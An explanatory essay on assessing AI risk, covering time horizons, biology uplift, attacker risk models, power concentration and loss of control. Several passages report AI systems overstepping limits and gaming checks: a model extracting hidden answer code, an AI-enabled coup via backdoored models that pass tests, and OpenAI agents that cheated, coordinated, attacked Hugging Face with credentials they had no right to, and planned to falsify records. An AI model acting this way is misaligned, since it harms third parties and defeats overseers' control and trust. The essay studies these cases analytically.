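METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its original set of tasks. These two values determine b in the formula p = 1/(1 + (t/289)^b), where p is the model's chance of success on a task of t minutes. Since p is 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27/289)^b must equal 0.25, so b is log(0.25)/log(27/289), or about 0.58. For an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.34, so the model's chance of success is 1/2.34, or about 43%.

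| Time a human needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.5. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours therefore has a fair chance at a task lasting a whole day, but fails about three in ten tasks that take a person an hour. A manager who heard only "five hours" would probably overestimate the model on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones.

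A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely, because a small error in measured success moves the halfway point a long way. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If b stays the same, those limits correspond to success rates of about 30% and 64% on the eight-hour task. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to 170 to 729 minutes (METR, 2026).

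Errors in the human times that METR lists for tasks can also make success seem to fall more gently with task length than it does. This would happen if some tasks listed at eight hours really take two, and some listed at two take eight. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for such errors might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out a correction of zero or a much larger one. For Opus 4.5, for example, applying the central estimates would steepen the curve to a b of about 0.76 and cut predicted success on an eight-hour task from 43% to 34%.

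The formula also doesn't work far outside the range of the data. It puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at under ten seconds, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A bank that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't tell from the published horizon whether the agent is that reliable.

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the model's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

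The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The humans who set the times know as little about the project as a new employee would, which probably makes the tasks look longer than they would be for someone who already knew it. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on those tasks would be between three and seven minutes.

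### Readings above sixteen hours

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on just 5 of those, and the other lengths were estimates. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

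A second problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. If METR counts them as failures, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts them as successes, it is measuring something other than the intended skill. The model's ability to get around the test is also useful evidence for assessing the risk of cyberattacks.

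METR's newest update is from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A threshold based only on the coding tasks would miss this weakness in judgement, and might place a model closer to independent research than it is.

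In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. These data have the great advantage of coming from actual work, but employees choose what to delegate. If they hand over messier tasks as the models improve, measured success can stay flat while ability rises. Naam's figures are a good reason not to forecast office productivity from a time horizon, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models are improving.

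### Novices in a biology laboratory

Capability thresholds assume that a model which knows how to do something dangerous will help people do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with hands-on laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

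Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

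Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

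Other results suggest AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

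The models had done well on written biology tests, but that didn't carry over to lab work. Judging from the logs, this may be because they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the assembly step, and a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone else do it. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow the cells successfully.

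These results may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only partway through, and more practised users might have got more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. For that generation of models, the trial weakens the inference that a model that scores well on tests will make a novice capable. It can't establish whether the same holds for the models of late 2026 or for trained biologists. Nor does it show that the safeguards companies added in 2025 were a mistake, since the interval reaches 2.62 and so doesn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

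### Attackers, access and defences

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts for their September 2026 paper, argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who wants to cause it, how they get access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A capability test leaves out these factors, so it can overstate or understate the danger.

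Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack with three steps, and that each step succeeds one time in ten. On average, one attack a year succeeds. A new model doubles the chance of success at every step, so if all 1,000 people use it, the number rises to eight. If the developer restricts access so that only 100 of them can use the model, the number falls to 1.7. Now suppose that suppliers also start checking orders for dangerous materials, which makes the second step ten times less likely to succeed for everyone. The number falls to 0.17, which is lower than before the model existed. The model's benchmark score would be the same in all three cases.

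Jackson and colleagues describe a method for putting realistic numbers into such a calculation. Analysts first use historical data to estimate the damage without AI. Experts then judge how much a given benchmark score would change each part of the estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the harm from a successful attack. A companion study applied this method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across attack types, in some cases by making attackers more skilled and in others by letting them attack more often or bringing in beginners. The choice of safeguard depends on which of these is happening, because stopping beginners from using a model does little about skilled attackers who work faster with it.

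Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, as the invented example does for any one attacker, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links quickly becomes laborious, since five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related and ten have 45. Most risk models also describe a single moment, so they leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Workshop participants thought that many results might be lower bounds, because analysts can cover only some of the possible attacks. A lower bound can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release, though it can help a government choose between two remedies.

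Few experts know both AI and the field of attack, so some researchers use language models to simulate such experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but circular, because the tool that estimates the danger has the same design as the system being assessed. For most of these problems, they prefer to build several imperfect risk models and compare them. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which is often what an official needs to know.

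Two of the authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also helped to score the developers' frameworks. The two papers share a preference for the methods of the nuclear industry and aviation, and they shouldn't count as independent votes for it. But the argument about attackers and defences stands without those methods. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. (Papadatos is an author of that paper too.)

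### Measuring before anyone is hurt

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a developer can measure its model's abilities before any harm occurs, even though it may never learn how many extremists are considering an attack. The tests that found the old flaw in OpenBSD, for example, did not depend on any estimate of who might exploit it. Risk models are harder to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but nobody has records of AI-enabled pandemics. Jackson and colleagues concede that their models lack this kind of validation, since waiting for the disasters that would provide it would defeat the purpose of building them.

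The case for judging AI by what it can do is strongest when a model fails the test. If experts with the best available tools can't get a model to help with a weapon, there is no need to know how many people want one, because the model would add little to what they can already do. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. When a model passes, the developer learns that harm is possible but doesn't learn how often to expect attacks. A capability threshold therefore makes more sense as a trigger for precautions and closer study than as a measure of danger.

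An inability argument can also stop being valid. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a model can do depends on prompts and tools, so a model that fails a test may pass it later because someone has connected it to better software. Stelling and colleagues add that an advanced system might conceal what it can do. The more common problem at present is that models pass nearly all the available tests, as they have on METR's older tasks. Developers can then no longer argue from inability and have to show that their safeguards work or that attackers would fail for other reasons.

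They need evidence about people for that, and they can gather some of it without waiting for a disaster. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check individual steps of a risk model. A larger version of the laboratory trial, using current models and including some participants with laboratory experience, would show whether the factor of 1.42 has grown, but not how many people intend to build a weapon.

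## Judging AI by who gains power from it

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, but not who will control it. Suppose an AI agent can read a million messages an hour and pick out the ones that criticise the tax office. It gets the same score whether a newspaper uses it to find complaints worth investigating or the tax office uses it to find the people who complain. An assessor who judges AI by who gains power from it asks what the newspaper and the tax office could each do with the agent, to whom, and who could stop them.

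Concentration of power means that a few firms, states or people gain a growing share of economic, political or coercive power through AI. The Safety Report has eight risk chapters, none of them on this subject, but the UN panel discusses it at some length. Four kinds of power need to be treated separately, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If a government takes over its country's three largest AI companies, private firms can no longer overcharge their customers, but the government gains a new way to watch its citizens.

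| Kind of power | What AI changes | What an assessor could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Training costs so much that few firms can compete, and other firms build on their models | Market shares, profit margins, the cost of switching supplier |
| State power over citizens | Software does watching and sorting that used to take thousands of officials | How many people a system monitors, how many officials could refuse an order, how often courts reverse a decision |
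| Power between states | Countries come to rely on foreign chips, cloud services and models | Computing power within a country's borders, and how long its public services would run if a supplier cut them off |
| Seizure of power by a small group | AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose help a coup needs | Who can change the systems' instructions, who can use the strongest models, what independent audits find |

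### Customers, citizens and foreign governments

A firm has market power if it can raise prices or dictate terms without losing its customers. According to the UN panel, a single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most AI chips. Firms in such positions can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and part of the increase is passed on to businesses that only rent AI, such as a bakery chain with a chatbot. But a large share does not prove market power. A firm with 80% of a market may keep its prices low because it fears new competitors, so an assessor also needs to know its profit margins and how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers.

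The panel warns that AI allows governments and businesses to monitor whole populations person by person. States used to need many people to spy on their citizens. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and they still couldn't listen to everyone. The panel also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. This may be because state media fill the training data with praise, in which case a government could influence what a chatbot tells people far outside its borders. The correlation doesn't prove that any government set out to do this.

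States often have power over one another because they can withhold something. If a country's hospitals run on a foreign model, it has to consider whether the supplier's government might switch the model off during a dispute over fishing rights. The panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and suggests reducing it through regional investment and wider access to computing power.

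The online post *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) goes further. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The post argues that if AGI gave one nation an overwhelming lead in productivity, other countries would lose their comparative advantages, so that nation would gain less from trade and have less reason to keep to international rules. This economic argument is incomplete. Suppose a day's work yields 60 shirts or 30 radios in a rich country and 6 shirts or 1 radio in a poor one. The rich country is better at making both, but it gives up 2 shirts to make a radio while the poor country gives up 6, so both gain if they trade radios for 4 shirts each. If AI multiplied the rich country's output of both goods by ten, that country would still give up 2 shirts per radio, and both would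 still gain from trade. The gains would disappear only if AI also made this trade-off the same in both countries, and the size of the productivity lead is no evidence that it would.

### What a concentration index measures

The UN panel's figures for 2025 show that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked computers that train and run models), China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so their managers make many of the decisions about safeguards and access.

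Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares and so gives large shares extra weight. For the three blocs' computing power, the index is 75² + 15² + 10² = 5,950. A monopoly would score 10,000, and under American merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. For notable models the index is about 4,260, so by this measure computing power is more concentrated among the blocs than notable models are.

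The result depends heavily on who counts as one owner. Suppose, with invented shares, that five American firms each hold 15% of the computing power, three Chinese firms each hold 5%, and ten firms elsewhere each hold 1%. The blocs' totals have not changed, but the index is now 1,210, which is not highly concentrated under the same guidelines. If a president can order all five American firms to stop serving a foreign country, 5,950 is the more realistic number for that country's government. If the firms can defeat the order in court, 1,210 is more realistic. Which case holds depends on law and politics, which the index does not measure.

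A country with a small share of computing power can also have a lot of leverage. The Netherlands is somewhere in the last 10%, yet without ASML's machines nobody could build the next generation of clusters at the usual pace. The index doesn't distinguish a cluster that predicts the shapes of proteins from one that compiles lists of dissidents, either. Although it is a reasonable first measure of who could set the terms in a market for computing power, it is a poor measure of who can coerce people.

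### AI Now's question about ownership

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, starts from political economy, which means asking who owns a technology, who profits from it and who bears the costs. Its current statement of this view, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025), repeats the institute's 2023 claim that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It adds that people use AI themselves, but companies and public bodies also use it on them. For example, a job applicant doesn't choose the software that rejects her and may not know it exists.

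The institute's 2025 report also argues that talk of AGI, national competition and inevitable innovation hides how concentrated the market is. A company facing a merger inquiry could tell the government that any delay will hand the lead to China, shifting officials' discussion from the merger to China.

This frame is useful because it directs attention to contracts, ownership and lobbying, which the other frames mostly ignore. But "fundamentally" is too strong. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether a company, a charity or a university owns it. Likewise, competition between states can be a real motive for a government even when a company uses it as an excuse.

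The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. If an open model is nearly as good as the best closed one, the closed model's owner should find it difficult to overcharge users. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months on various benchmarks. In October 2025, using its combined index, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the two estimates don't prove that the gap has shrunk, but a lag of months is short by the standards of most industries.

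METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of the lag. If horizons double every 4.6 months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as a model three months behind can. Many customers would accept that gap for a free model. However, the comparison covers only released models. The UN panel reports that developers have limited some models with strong cyber capabilities to selected organisations, so open models may be further behind the best models these companies have.

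The main reply on AI Now's behalf is that running AI at scale takes scarce computing power, even if the weights are cheap. If two firms download the same model and each chip can run 20 agents at once, a firm with 1,000 chips can run 20,000 agents and a firm with 100,000 chips can run 2 million. The larger firm can test a hundred times as many product designs or send a hundred times as many sales messages, though its model is no better. Few of the people who can download a model could match the spending of the largest cloud and technology companies, which the panel expects to invest about $770 billion in 2026, more than ten times the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies it tracks.

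Some uses of AI need much less computing power. The panel reports that developers can adapt even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier models, so a minor political party could run a propaganda campaign without a data centre. Open weights also give states some protection from each other, since a foreign supplier can't revoke a model that a ministry has already downloaded. But if the ministry runs it on rented American servers, it depends on the server provider instead. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of AI Now's claim, in which the largest firms' power depends more on owning computers than on having exclusive models.

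### Rulers who no longer need workers

People with market power still need others as customers, employees and taxpayers. Some writers fear that AI will remove much of this need. The best short statement of this fear is an online essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that AI that replaces labour makes people less important relative to factories, data centres and other non-human means of production. Society then has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge.

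Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a fuller version of the argument the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises it, a ruler who can live off oil relies less on an educated, productive population and so has less reason to pay for schools and roads or to grant freedoms. Automation might put the rulers of advanced economies in a similar position. A finance minister who gets most of her revenue from taxing wages will lose money if the schools are bad, but if most of it comes from data centres, she can neglect the schools at little cost to the budget. Similarly, a company that offers good pay and parental leave because it can't find enough engineers would have less reason to offer them if AI could do the engineers' work.

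The analogy with oil is weaker than some of its users suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the units of text that AI models process, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar income per person from oil and other resources from 1995 to 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when it was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats rulers face, since a ruler who fears an uprising has a reason to spend money on the population even if he doesn't need its taxes.

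Norway is the usual counterexample among democracies. It invests its oil profits in a state fund that, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, so its success doesn't show that a weaker state could do the same. Pensioners are perhaps a better example. Most no longer work, but political parties compete for their support because they vote. If votes alone can protect pensioners, they might protect everyone else after automation.

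Defenders of the argument can answer that votes and uprisings work only while people can enforce them. A government that ignores an election result needs police officers to cooperate, and at present many might refuse. Automated police would remove that obstacle, and AI surveillance would make an uprising easier to prevent. The argument is therefore strongest when AI both replaces citizens' work and increases the state's power over them. If AI only replaces their work, critics can still point to Norway.

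Other critics doubt that AI will replace most workers. The optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* expect people to do "AI-augmented" versions of their jobs and to retrain when a job disappears, as many did after earlier waves of automation. Workers can also earn more even as their share of national income falls. If a country's income rises from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their income rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, a technological change that reduced labour's share would raise wages. The result assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't apply where labour's share falls because powerful firms take more. The paper also warns that democratic governments may become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

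Wages might rise for a while but not keep rising. The UN panel cites one scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold, but wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Present conditions are far from this scenario, and the panel also reports forecasts of very modest effects. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI is not evidence that employers, let alone governments, can do without workers in general.

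Tax revenue may give an earlier sign. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its benchmark case, automation raises the economy's output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. If public services expand with demand, further automation in the public sector adds to fiscal pressure in all but two EU member states. Under present tax laws, these governments would lose revenue they rely on if workers were replaced, which gives them a motive to protect jobs. They could also raise taxes on capital, which would make them less dependent on workers. An assessor could track the share of revenue that comes from wages to see how a government's dependence on workers is changing.

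In the model, if foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds in a country without AI companies of its own, the income they take abroad also escapes that country's tax on consumption and, under some rules, its tax on capital. The country might then lose wages as well as the tax revenue it would need to support the people who had earned them.

*Position* proposes that governments pass an AI tax while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. It treats citizens' loss of this influence as part of "gradual disempowerment". Passing the tax early wouldn't be enough, because a tax on AI use would make the treasury more dependent on AI companies, which is the condition the paper warns about. The law would also have to give citizens a claim on the money that a later government couldn't easily cancel.

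### A coup with few accomplices

In August 1991 the head of the KGB and the Soviet defence minister joined an attempt to depose Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Plotters have always needed help from people who can refuse, desert or warn the other side. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems more broadly capable than people could remove that need, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

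The most direct way for a leader to gain power from AI is to replace people with AI systems loyal to him. A lieutenant may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk may leak an illegal order. If a head of state fills the army and the ministries with AI systems trained to obey only him, he no longer has to persuade soldiers and officials to cooperate. He could do this gradually and legally, presenting each replacement as a way to save money.

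Another way is to build in a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or someone who can tamper with its training, makes a model that behaves impartially in tests but serves him when he needs it to. An army might buy thousands of robots that run on the model and find nothing wrong with them. If developers then use the model to help train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them without further tampering.

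A small group, such as a few executives or officials, could also gain exclusive access to strong systems and use them for weapons design, cyberattacks, strategy and persuasion before anyone else has their equal. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal to such a group, although it may mean little to a company choosing a chatbot, because a group that can disable an opponent's communications needs the advantage only once.

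In each case the AI system does what someone wants, so none of this requires it to rebel. But a commenter on the paper's online version argues that a coup attempt would also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and couldn't easily use people to monitor them.

These arguments concern systems that do not exist yet, and no coup so far has worked this way. A plotter would also need robots or weapons that AI can operate, electricity to run them, and a way to deal with rivals who have good models of their own. Waiting for a failed attempt before checking would still be a mistake, because some of the conditions are visible in advance. An auditor can find out whether one person can change a military system's instructions without a second signature, and who may use a company's strongest model without leaving a record. Hidden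 loyalties in a model are much harder to find. The UN panel notes that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a model might pass a test despite having a hidden loyalty.

### Fewer developers or more

Having more developers could reduce the danger of concentrated power, but the opposing argument is that a few are easier to supervise. A regulator with 60 inspectors can send 20 to each of three companies, but only 3 to each of twenty. Each additional developer also adds to the risk of a catastrophe. If each has an independent 2% chance a year of releasing a model that enables one, the chance of at least one such release is about 6% a year with three developers and 33% with twenty. Competition may also tempt developers to cut corners, and the panel warns of a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

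Open weights make supervision even harder. The panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" once the weights are public, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. The developer of a closed model can at least cut off a customer, though the panel considers even closed models' protections currently insufficient.

Having only a few developers makes supervision possible but does not ensure it. There are few frontier developers now, and according to the panel, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A company that supplies the army, the tax office and the hospitals will also be hard to punish. The 2% in the calculation can change, because a developer without rivals may become careless, and nobody else has a comparable model to check its claims against. The calculation also leaves out seizure of power, which becomes easier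 when a single company has the only strong system.

Separating the number of companies that build the strongest models from the number of people who can use and inspect them resolves part of the dispute. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems among several independent groups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and having governments buy critical systems from more than one provider. A country could license three developers and still require each to give the courts, the legislature and outside auditors access to its best model. That would make it harder for one group to gain exclusive access, but it would do little for a bank that pays too much for AI or a foreign government that fears being cut off. The case for having fewer suppliers is much stronger for a model that can design a pathogen than for software that writes up hospital notes, where misuse is unlikely to kill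 thousands of people and twenty suppliers are plainly better than three.

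## Judging AI by whether people keep control of it

Asking who gains power from AI assumes that somebody directs it, but other assessors ask whether anybody will be able to direct it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up this question in September 2026 in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

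The word "reliably" makes the panel's definition of loss of control broader than the Safety Report's. Suppose a port lets an AI agent schedule its cranes, and the agent ignores the stop command in one drill out of twenty. The port has arguably lost control already by the panel's definition, because nobody can count on the command. It has not lost control by the Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, because it can still cut the electricity. Bengio helps to lead both groups, so readers could easily assume that the term means the same in both documents.

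### Three conditions and what they multiply to

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system. The system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with its users' intentions), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. At the port, managers want short delays, but the agent's goal might be short *recorded* delays. The agent would be capable enough if it were skilled at altering records, and its environment would let it pursue the goal if it could get into the port's log.

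Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 0.3 chance that training has left the agent with that goal. If it has, there is a 0.5 chance the agent is skilled enough to act on it, and if both are true, a 0.2 chance it can get into the log. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.03.

The second and third numbers have to be conditional probabilities because the conditions affect each other. A skilled agent is more likely to find a way into a log that the port believes it has closed. The panel warns that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions. If a better model raised the 0.5 to 0.8 and, by finding more openings, also raised the 0.2 to 0.4, the product would be 0.096, more than three times the original.

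If 100 ports each ran such an agent, each with a 3% chance of failure, and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

Ports that rent the same model probably wouldn't be independent of each other, because they would share its skill and whatever goal it learned in training. If they also run the same logging software, they share its weaknesses.

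| What the 100 ports share | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | About 3 |
| The model, and so its goal and capability | 15% | 20 |
| The model and the environment | 3% | 100 |

Every row averages three failures per hundred ports across all outcomes, so an insurer covering a single port could charge the same premium in each case. A government that needs its ports to unload food should worry most about the last row, because in that row all the ports would fail together.

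Shared causes also make a good record less reassuring. If failures were independent, a trial in which all 100 agents behaved well would be strong evidence that the 3% estimate was too high. If the ports share every cause of failure, the government should expect such a result 97% of the time even when the estimate is right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also become linked by communicating, as they did in the panel's test case, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. In early July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises that each was meant to do alone. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck, mostly on those, looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and began leaving messages on a shared board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8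 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files. Hoping to learn how OpenAI would score them, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and no person directed the individual steps.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. They attacked because they had read a research paper about the exercises and mistakenly concluded that a grader would check how each agent had got its answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have just handed in their answers.

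The disclosed damage was small. Scientific American reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company found no evidence of changes to its public models.

The way the attack ended is less reassuring. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and agents had continued to compromise parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had also had an earlier warning on 4 July, when agents' activity caused an outage. It investigated, paused some evaluations and then approved a restart on 7 July, but agents were exchanging messages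 again the next day.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Hindustan Times reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it was, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The panel treats it as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and gives no probability or date for anything worse. OpenAI did not constrain its agents for about a week, so that part of the panel's definition seems to fit. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have stopped them, since for most of that time it wasn't trying. Under the Safety Report's stricter definition, this was not a loss of control, because people regained control.

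### Weak security or goals learned in training

The panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying interpretation is that agents trained by today's methods may acquire "goals of their own", break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done.

The difference matters because better models reduce one problem and worsen the other. A more competent port agent will make fewer mistakes about how much a crane can lift, but if it is trying to keep recorded delays low, it will also hide more of them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel making this distinction and putting the OpenAI agents in the second category.

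There is plenty of evidence for the security reading. The panel lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from the project that grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, argues that known methods would have prevented the attack. It distinguishes alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from control, which restricts the system from outside, and expects extra money to do more good if spent on control. The essay also admits having been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This is awkward for the security reading, because a remedy that companies know about but don't use will not stop the next attack.

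METR's findings on motive bear on the second reading. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The classifier, which could assign an agent several motives, found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 hoped for solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

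These results rule out an innocent misunderstanding, at least for the agents that wrote down that they were exceeding their task. They also suggest that the agents' "goals of their own" were narrow, since most pursued a passing score rather than freedom or power. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation with the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they planned to falsify their records, they intended to fool the automated scorer. This is only modestly reassuring, because falsified records would also mislead a person who relied on them.

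Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, which wanting to pass doesn't explain. One agent, which still had a large budget, reasoned that its own chances were already near zero and that the sacrifice was rational. This behaviour may be a learned habit of cooperation, or an odd effect of many copies of similar models reading each other's messages.

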